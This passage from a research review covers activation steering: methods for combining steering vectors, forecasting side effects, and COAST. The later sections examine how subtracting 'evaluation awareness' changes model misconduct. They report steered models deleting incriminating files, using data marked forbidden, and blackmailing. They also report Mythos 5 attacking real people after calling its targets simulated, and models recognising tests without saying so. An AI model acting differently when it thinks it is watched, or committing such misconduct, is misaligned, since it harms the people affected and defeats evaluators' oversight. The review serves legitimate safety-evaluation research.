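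| Activation Addition | 0.162 (34.1) | 0.403 (6.6) |
| Language model arithmetic | 0.163 (6.8) | 0.214 (173.9) |
| GCAV, answers unchecked | 0.123 (8.2) | 0.349 (4.4) |
| GCAV, answers checked | 0.088 (21.3) | 0.396 (5.5) |

The better version halved toxicity in the chat model, but neither version lowered it by more than 16% in the untuned model. Language model arithmetic scored lowest there mainly because it gave short, irrelevant replies such as "What?". GCAV's weights were only weakly correlated with the toxicity of the prompt (0.23 and 0.15). Setting a weight for each input may therefore explain only part of GCAV's advantage over Activation Addition, which also uses a different vector.

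When Zhang and colleagues controlled positive sentiment, formality and sport at once, they strengthened all three. As they steered more strongly towards sport, text generated with GCAV contained more of it, while formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable. With Activation Addition, a stronger sport vector hardly affected the amount of sport but changed the other two considerably.

### A test of two to four vectors

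Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared simpler ways of combining vectors. They made persona vectors for 36 writing traits, such as rhyme, emojis and a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait alone, they found the best strength and the better of two layers, 16 and 20. They then applied vectors in pairs, using four methods:

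- **Orthogonalised:** remove one vector's component along the other, then add both.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own strength and add the average.
- **Unit norm:** rescale both vectors to a length of one, average them and apply a single strength.

Language models rated trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. The changes in the table are relative to steering with one vector.

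| Method | Qwen, change in expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, change in expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Trait expression fell by more than 15 points in every case, and only the unit-norm method kept coherence above the researchers' threshold of 75. The choice of layer mattered most for Qwen, where moving from layer 16 to layer 20 halved the loss of expression but reduced coherence by 21 points. One trait also often dominated the other. With the tuned mean on Llama, for example, the two traits averaged 61.9 and 42.8.

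Averaging two vectors halves the strength of each, which probably explains part of the loss. But expression also fell with the orthogonalised method, which doesn't average. That method removes the overlap from only one of the vectors. In the earlier example, removing f's component along s stops f from affecting sycophancy, but subtracting s still reduces friendliness.

When Subbiah and colleagues combined four steering vectors to write summaries and emails, most methods produced no measurable expression of the traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, found that the outcome for a pair of traits depends on whether the model already shows each one by default. In one model, steering raised hyperbole and rudeness by more than 40 points but didn't increase respectfulness, which the model already showed.

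Subbiah and colleagues searched only positive steering strengths, so their results concern amplification. Several negative weights might combine more smoothly than several positive ones, since Izawa and colleagues found that subtracting a trait harms coherence less than adding it. But when the subtracted vectors overlap, their combined effect can be stronger than intended.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

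Joint calculations can't protect a behaviour that the operator hasn't thought of. Raj had found that the overlap between vectors predicted such side effects poorly, and Ong and colleagues examined the question on a much larger scale. They defined 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, asking clarifying questions and making minimal changes to code, and tested them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

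In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. With each of these, the researchers generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, ranging from negative to positive. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of a straight line through the ratings measured how much one behaviour's vector affected another behaviour.

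Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a clear effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for explaining policies clearly when declining a request raised initiative (making unrequested suggestions and proposing next steps) by 1.09 points. Random vectors had almost no effect.

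About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which many vectors made answers either terser or more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and explanation. Subtracting one of these behaviours is therefore likely to reduce the others too.

Overlap between the vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that overlap, measured by cosine, is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Vectors with a small overlap with the refusal vector could also change refusals.

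### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecast takes some of the later layers into account. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for measuring the effects directly. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the activations of unsteered answers at the steering layer and at another layer four or five layers later.
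2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour, fit a probe r, a vector that predicts the behaviour's rating from the later activation.
4. To forecast how a steering vector v will affect the behaviour, calculate r·(Wv).

If the result is positive, adding v should increase the behaviour and subtracting v should reduce it. In the two-vector example, the forecast uses the friendliness probe times Ws instead of s·f. This product need not equal the sycophancy probe times Wf, so the predicted effect of adding s on friendliness can differ from the predicted effect of adding f on sycophancy.

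The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. But the plain cosine was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the difference between it and the forecast was not statistically clear in any model.

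The forecast has a clearer advantage over the cosine in ranking which behaviours a new vector will increase or reduce most. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ones, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. The forecast also covers behaviours that have no working vector of their own.

But the forecast missed most of the largest side effects. The tenth it predicted to be largest included only 18% to 23% of the side effects that were actually largest. When it identified one of these, it got the direction right at least 90% of the time. An operator can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but not what to skip. The ratings behind it are also uncertain. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only four behaviours.

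The strengths ran from negative to positive, so the measurements cover suppression as well as amplification. But fitting one straight line to both assumes that subtracting a vector reverses the effects of adding it. Raj's hallucination vector increased hallucination with either sign, and a vector like that would have a slope near zero and look harmless. Ong and colleagues found that this kind of curvature was usually small, though a straight line fitted poorly in 12% to 23% of the cases they checked, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

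### COAST: looking for the least disruptive change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to reduce side effects without forecasting them one by one. Their method, COAST, first rescales the activation h to a length of one. The operator then chooses a target for its cosine with the steering direction. Many different activations meet the target. If the steering direction points to the north pole of a globe, they are all the points on one line of latitude. COAST looks for the point x on that line with the lowest value of

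average of (g·(x − h))²

where g stands for the model's activations on ordinary text, also rescaled to a length of one. Nguyen and colleagues used 100,000 tokens of web text for this. The formula treats a change as costly if it lies along directions that the model uses heavily, and as cheap if it lies along directions that the model rarely uses.

An older method, Slerp, goes straight to the nearest point on the line of latitude, which would be the best choice if every direction carried the same penalty. COAST starts at that point and moves along the line towards a lower penalty, in practice by a single step, then restores the activation's original length. The steered models ran 0.9% to 4% slower than unsteered ones.

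The researchers tested COAST on refusal in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on six general tests of 100 questions each. For the same effect on refusal, COAST preserved up to 20 percentage points more accuracy than simply adding a vector. But Slerp's accuracy, averaged over all strengths, was within 0.4 points of COAST's in every model. Most of the advantage over simple addition therefore comes from what COAST and Slerp have in common, such as preserving the activation's length. The cost formula may help more with written maths, where COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than Slerp in all four models.

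Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the calculated harm rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six tests in one model. But these comparisons combined weak and strong steering, and stronger steering would increase the calculated harm and reduce accuracy in any case, so the correlations don't show that the formula can identify the safer of two equally strong interventions.

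The targets ranged from +1 to −1, and the researchers multiplied each one by the size of the activation's existing cosine with the steering direction. COAST could therefore weaken or reverse that alignment but not strengthen it, so the test was closer to suppression than to amplification. But the test covered only one behaviour, and the accuracy tests would miss most changes in manner or character.

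The choice of reference text could also leave important behaviours unprotected. Web text probably contains few admissions of mistakes, so the formula may do little to prevent changes to that behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that operators choose reference text to suit their priorities, but operators must then know in advance which behaviours need protecting.

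## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, from 2025

Developers also use negative steering to check their safety tests. Before releasing a model, they place it in invented scenarios that tempt it to do harm, such as deleting evidence or blackmailing an executive. A model that behaves well because it recognises a scenario as a test may behave worse in real use. Since 2025, researchers have tried subtracting this recognition, called evaluation awareness, from models' activations to see whether the good behaviour remains.

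Models represent the difference between a test and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that simple linear classifiers could use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts from real ones. The classifiers also labelled existing safety tests as tests, so the model probably represents those tests as artificial.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

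The best-known experiment appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used 100 honeypots, scenarios in which the model acts as an agent and has an opportunity for misconduct. The model took none of them, but more than 80% of its responses mentioned that the scenario looked like a test.

Anthropic had already found signs that training had strengthened the model's recognition of tests. Sparse-autoencoder features for fake and fictional content were more active on the honeypot prompts in the final model than in an early version. The researchers also subtracted an earlier model's logits, which amplifies the differences between the two models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier model, stronger amplification produced more mentions of a test, often earlier in the response. It also made the answers blunter. When a user stated incorrect facts, the amplified model sometimes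 began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic suggests that reducing sycophancy too far could lead to rudeness.

The researchers then chose 14 vectors to subtract at every token. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario", and another contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation. The researchers set the strengths by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't seriously degrade the text. They excluded garbled responses.

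On the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often. The effect on misconduct was smaller and differed between tests:

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, vectors subtracted | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
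| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Anthropic also subtracted ten random features on the honeypots. This reduced mentions of tests by less and never led to misconduct. That is good evidence that disruption alone didn't cause the increase in misconduct, at least for the ten chosen features, which had the same length as the random ones. The four vectors from prompt pairs had different lengths, so the random features are a weaker control for them.

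In the card's main example, the model plays an assistant whose misconduct is about to be exposed. Unsteered, it refused to delete the incriminating files and did not mention a test. When one of those four vectors, the testing-versus-conversation vector, was subtracted, the model deleted the files without writing anything about the decision. Even when it misbehaves without steering, it usually writes something about such a decision. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available, or may have impaired its reasoning.

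The researchers also tried the vectors in 50 longer scenarios run by another AI model acting as an auditor. Two of the vectors, "fake or suspicious content" and fictional-versus-real, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one scenario, the model trained a content filter on private data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the rules. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent.

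An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to the same subtraction and sometimes misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Later training had therefore improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. Anthropic also checked 1,000 unsteered responses from this earlier version. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. Evaluation awareness, as these features measure it, therefore explains little of the natural variation in the model's behaviour.

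### A model with a known answer

Nobody knows how Claude would have acted if it had taken the honeypots for real, so Anthropic had no right answer to compare the steered behaviour with. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, created a case with a known answer. They trained a model to add type hints, optional notes on what kind of data a piece of Python code handles, when it is in a test but not in real use. The training had two stages:

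1. They trained the model on documents that described it as using type hints only in tests, and as recognising that a particular cue always means a test.
2. They had the model write code in test settings, and trained it further on answers that contained type hints.

The resulting model used type hints more often in tests than in real use. Hua and colleagues then steered it towards real use, which is the same as subtracting a vector for testing. It then behaved as it would in real use, even when the cue was present. They had made the vector from the original model, before either stage of training, so an auditor might be able to use a vector from an early version of a model to examine a later one.

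Type hints have no moral content, so a general weakening of the model's ethics can't explain this result. Disruption could in principle explain it, because a damaged model might leave out optional notes. Experiments of this kind therefore still need random vectors for comparison. Awareness of being tested may also be easier to remove when researchers have planted it than when it develops during ordinary training.

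*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports weaker results from steering. It uses a model that outputs a special marker more often when the context looks like a test. Ending the system prompt with a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. Steering vectors worked less well than this prompt, just as vectors had worked less well than prompts in Wu, Yu and colleagues' suppression tests. Telling the model that it was deployed also had much less effect than denying the evaluation, perhaps because a developer can still evaluate a deployed model. However, a more suspicious model might treat an explicit denial as a sign of a test.

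### Test awareness in open reasoning models

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that write out their reasoning. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One version in each pair named a plausible website, and the other named an obviously invented one, with an address ending in something like "mockplatform.example".

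Abdelnabi and Salem used a language model to mark the passages where the model under study reasoned about whether the user was testing it. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations in these passages from those in ordinary reasoning, which gave them a direction m for awareness. In the feed-forward blocks, they then found the 800 rows of parameters most similar to m and added αm to each, with a negative α to suppress awareness and a positive α to increase it.

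The table gives the percentage of responses to their own requests in which the reasoning showed evaluation awareness.

| Model | Unedited | Suppressed | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 17.7 | 0.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.9 | 6.2 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.7 | 0.9 | 27.9 |

On a sample of 100 HarmBench requests, suppression reduced the rate to zero in all three models. But these figures measure only what the models wrote. The direction m came from passages that discuss tests, and from one of the last layers. As with Fang and colleagues' feature for repeated checking, the edit may therefore have removed some of the talk about tests without removing the models' recognition that they were being tested.

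The effect on harmful behaviour depended on the model and the task. Suppressing awareness of being tested doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. But when the details were obviously invented, increasing that awareness made the models carry out more harmful tasks, possibly because a model has less reason to refuse a task it treats as make-believe.

In a similar case in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would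 harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model calls the scenario a simulation in its reasoning.

The kind of test can also affect a model's behaviour. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector made from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast evaluation by an automated grader with evaluation by a human. Steering towards the automated grader increased misconduct in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and steering towards the human reduced it. In a blackmail scenario, steering towards the automated grader slightly improved behaviour, and steering towards the human had no effect. Both ends of the vector represent an evaluation, so the changes can't come simply from making the model more or less aware of being tested.

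### Claude Opus 4.6 and the GLM-5 replication

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a stricter control than random features. It made vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Two of the four evaluation vectors came from pairs of prompts that used system prompts from Hua and colleagues, and the other two came from the testing-versus-conversation and fictional-versus-real pairs in the earlier experiment. Anthropic subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise odd output remained negligible.

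Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had much effect in the automated audits. Subtracting it made the model mention tests less often and cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts. The model's overall misconduct rate rose above the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5's but stayed below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Unrelated vectors had substantially smaller effects. In scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero whichever vector Anthropic subtracted. Scores on two biology tasks didn't change significantly either, so there was no sign that the model was hiding its abilities.

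Anthropic also checked whether the model still recognised the blackmail scenario as a test without saying so. It applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each response. Subtracting the testing-versus-conversation vector nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness fell from a very high rate to a still fairly high one. The absolute rates are uncertain because a response counted as aware if the oracle's description of any one of the 50 tokens suggested a test. If the oracle were wrong about 2% of tokens, it would wrongly flag about 64% of responses. The fall is more informative, and suggests that steering reduced recognition as well as mentions of it.

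UK AISI's Model Transparency Team then repeated the method on GLM-5, a model with public parameters. The fullest account of the results is Smith's AI-generated news report, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. One of the team's control vectors contrasted placing a book on the bottom shelf with placing it on the top shelf. In the blackmail scenario, it reportedly changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts did. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and often wrote that it was in a test.

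The team monitored maths and tool-use scores to check that steering hadn't badly damaged the model. The effects on behaviour sometimes reversed as steering strength increased. One vector could also reduce mentions of a test while making misconduct less likely in the responses that didn't mention one. Smith gives no exact rates, so it is hard to judge how often such controls have large effects. According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably show real differences in behaviour under test, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

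The controls may have given different results partly because some models were closer to misbehaving than others. Bigelow and colleagues' formula implies that the same steering changes a behaviour's probability much less when that probability is close to 0% or 100%. An unrelated vector could therefore look harmless in Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never blackmailed anyone, but have a large effect in a model that was close to blackmailing someone.

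Rates near zero also make suppression hard to measure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge's average scores for unsteered Qwen and Olmo models were close to zero on 1,000 test prompts, so steering had little room to lower them.

### Three explanations for more misconduct

Suppose a model misbehaves more after an operator subtracts an evaluation vector. One explanation is that awareness of the test had been masking its usual behaviour, and steering removed the mask. Another is that the vector also contains some of the model's values or caution, so subtracting it makes the model worse whether or not it suspects a test. The extra misconduct may also come from general disruption, which could make the model less likely to think through what it is doing. These explanations predict different results in further experiments:

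| Experiment | Mask removed | Direct effect on values | General disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract unrelated vectors that disturb the model equally | No similar rise | No similar rise | Similar rise |
| Subtract the evaluation vector where the model doesn't suspect a test | No rise | Rise | Rise |
| Persuade the model by other means that the situation is real | Rise | No rise | No rise |

More than one explanation can be true at once, in which case the sizes of the effects matter more than whether a rise occurs.

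Testing for disruption requires many unrelated vectors, since a few may happen to have little effect. An evaluation vector that was no different from the controls would have a one-in-eleven chance of causing the largest rise if there were ten controls, and a one-in-a-hundred chance if there were 99. Researchers who try several evaluation vectors and report the strongest need even more controls. They should also test each control in both directions, because the book vector increased blackmail in one direction and prevented it in the other. Matching the vectors' length may not be enough, and Raj's study of behaviour and ability also matched how much the vectors disturbed the model's predictions.

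Comparing the evaluation vector with unrelated vectors can't show whether suppressing awareness of testing reveals how the model would otherwise behave or directly changes its values, because both explanations predict that the evaluation vector will have a different effect from the others. Anthropic considers a direct effect on values less likely in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the prompt pairs it used don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features it chose don't seem to represent ethics. But the "fake or suspicious content" feature makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Subtracting it could make a model less likely to notice fraud in the scenario, although that wouldn't explain why the model used private data after writing that this broke the rules.

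Anthropic raises the related possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, even in real use. If so, subtracting evaluation awareness would remove a safeguard that real users normally encounter, making the steered model look more dangerous than the released one.

Evaluation awareness may also overlap with other traits. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding sycophancy features to GPT-OSS-20b increased evaluation awareness about as much as adding scheming features. If the overlap works in both directions, subtracting evaluation awareness could also change how sycophantic a model is.

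The best way to test whether subtracting the vector directly affects a model's values is to do it when the model doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic's financial-crimes test came closest to this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10% of responses. Steering caused no misconduct there, which fits the idea that subtracting the vector only reveals how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. But the model may have recognised the test more often than it mentioned it, and it showed no misconduct before steering either.

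*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments that altered a model's written reasoning about being in a test, without using steering vectors. This produced a statistically clear change in how often the model acted covertly, which neither disruption from steering nor an ethical component in a vector can explain. The result supports the view that some models behave differently because they recognise a test, though the effect was only partial.

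### Practice in 2026

Anthropic continued to use the method with Claude Opus 4.5. Subtracting evaluation awareness made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misconduct. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used three vectors derived from prompt pairs and found a modest effect on deception and important omissions, slightly larger than in previous models.

Counting how often models mention being tested has become less informative, because they can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, evidence from inside the model suggested that in about 29% of audit transcripts it considered whether it was being tested without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested.

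Steering may also become harder to use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that changed their answers without breaking them. If this also holds for evaluation awareness, it would be harder in larger models to find a strength that has an effect without mainly disrupting the model.

An evaluator can instead try to prevent the model from suspecting a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated it, even in capable models. UK AISI has built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, to create a more realistic test environment that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.
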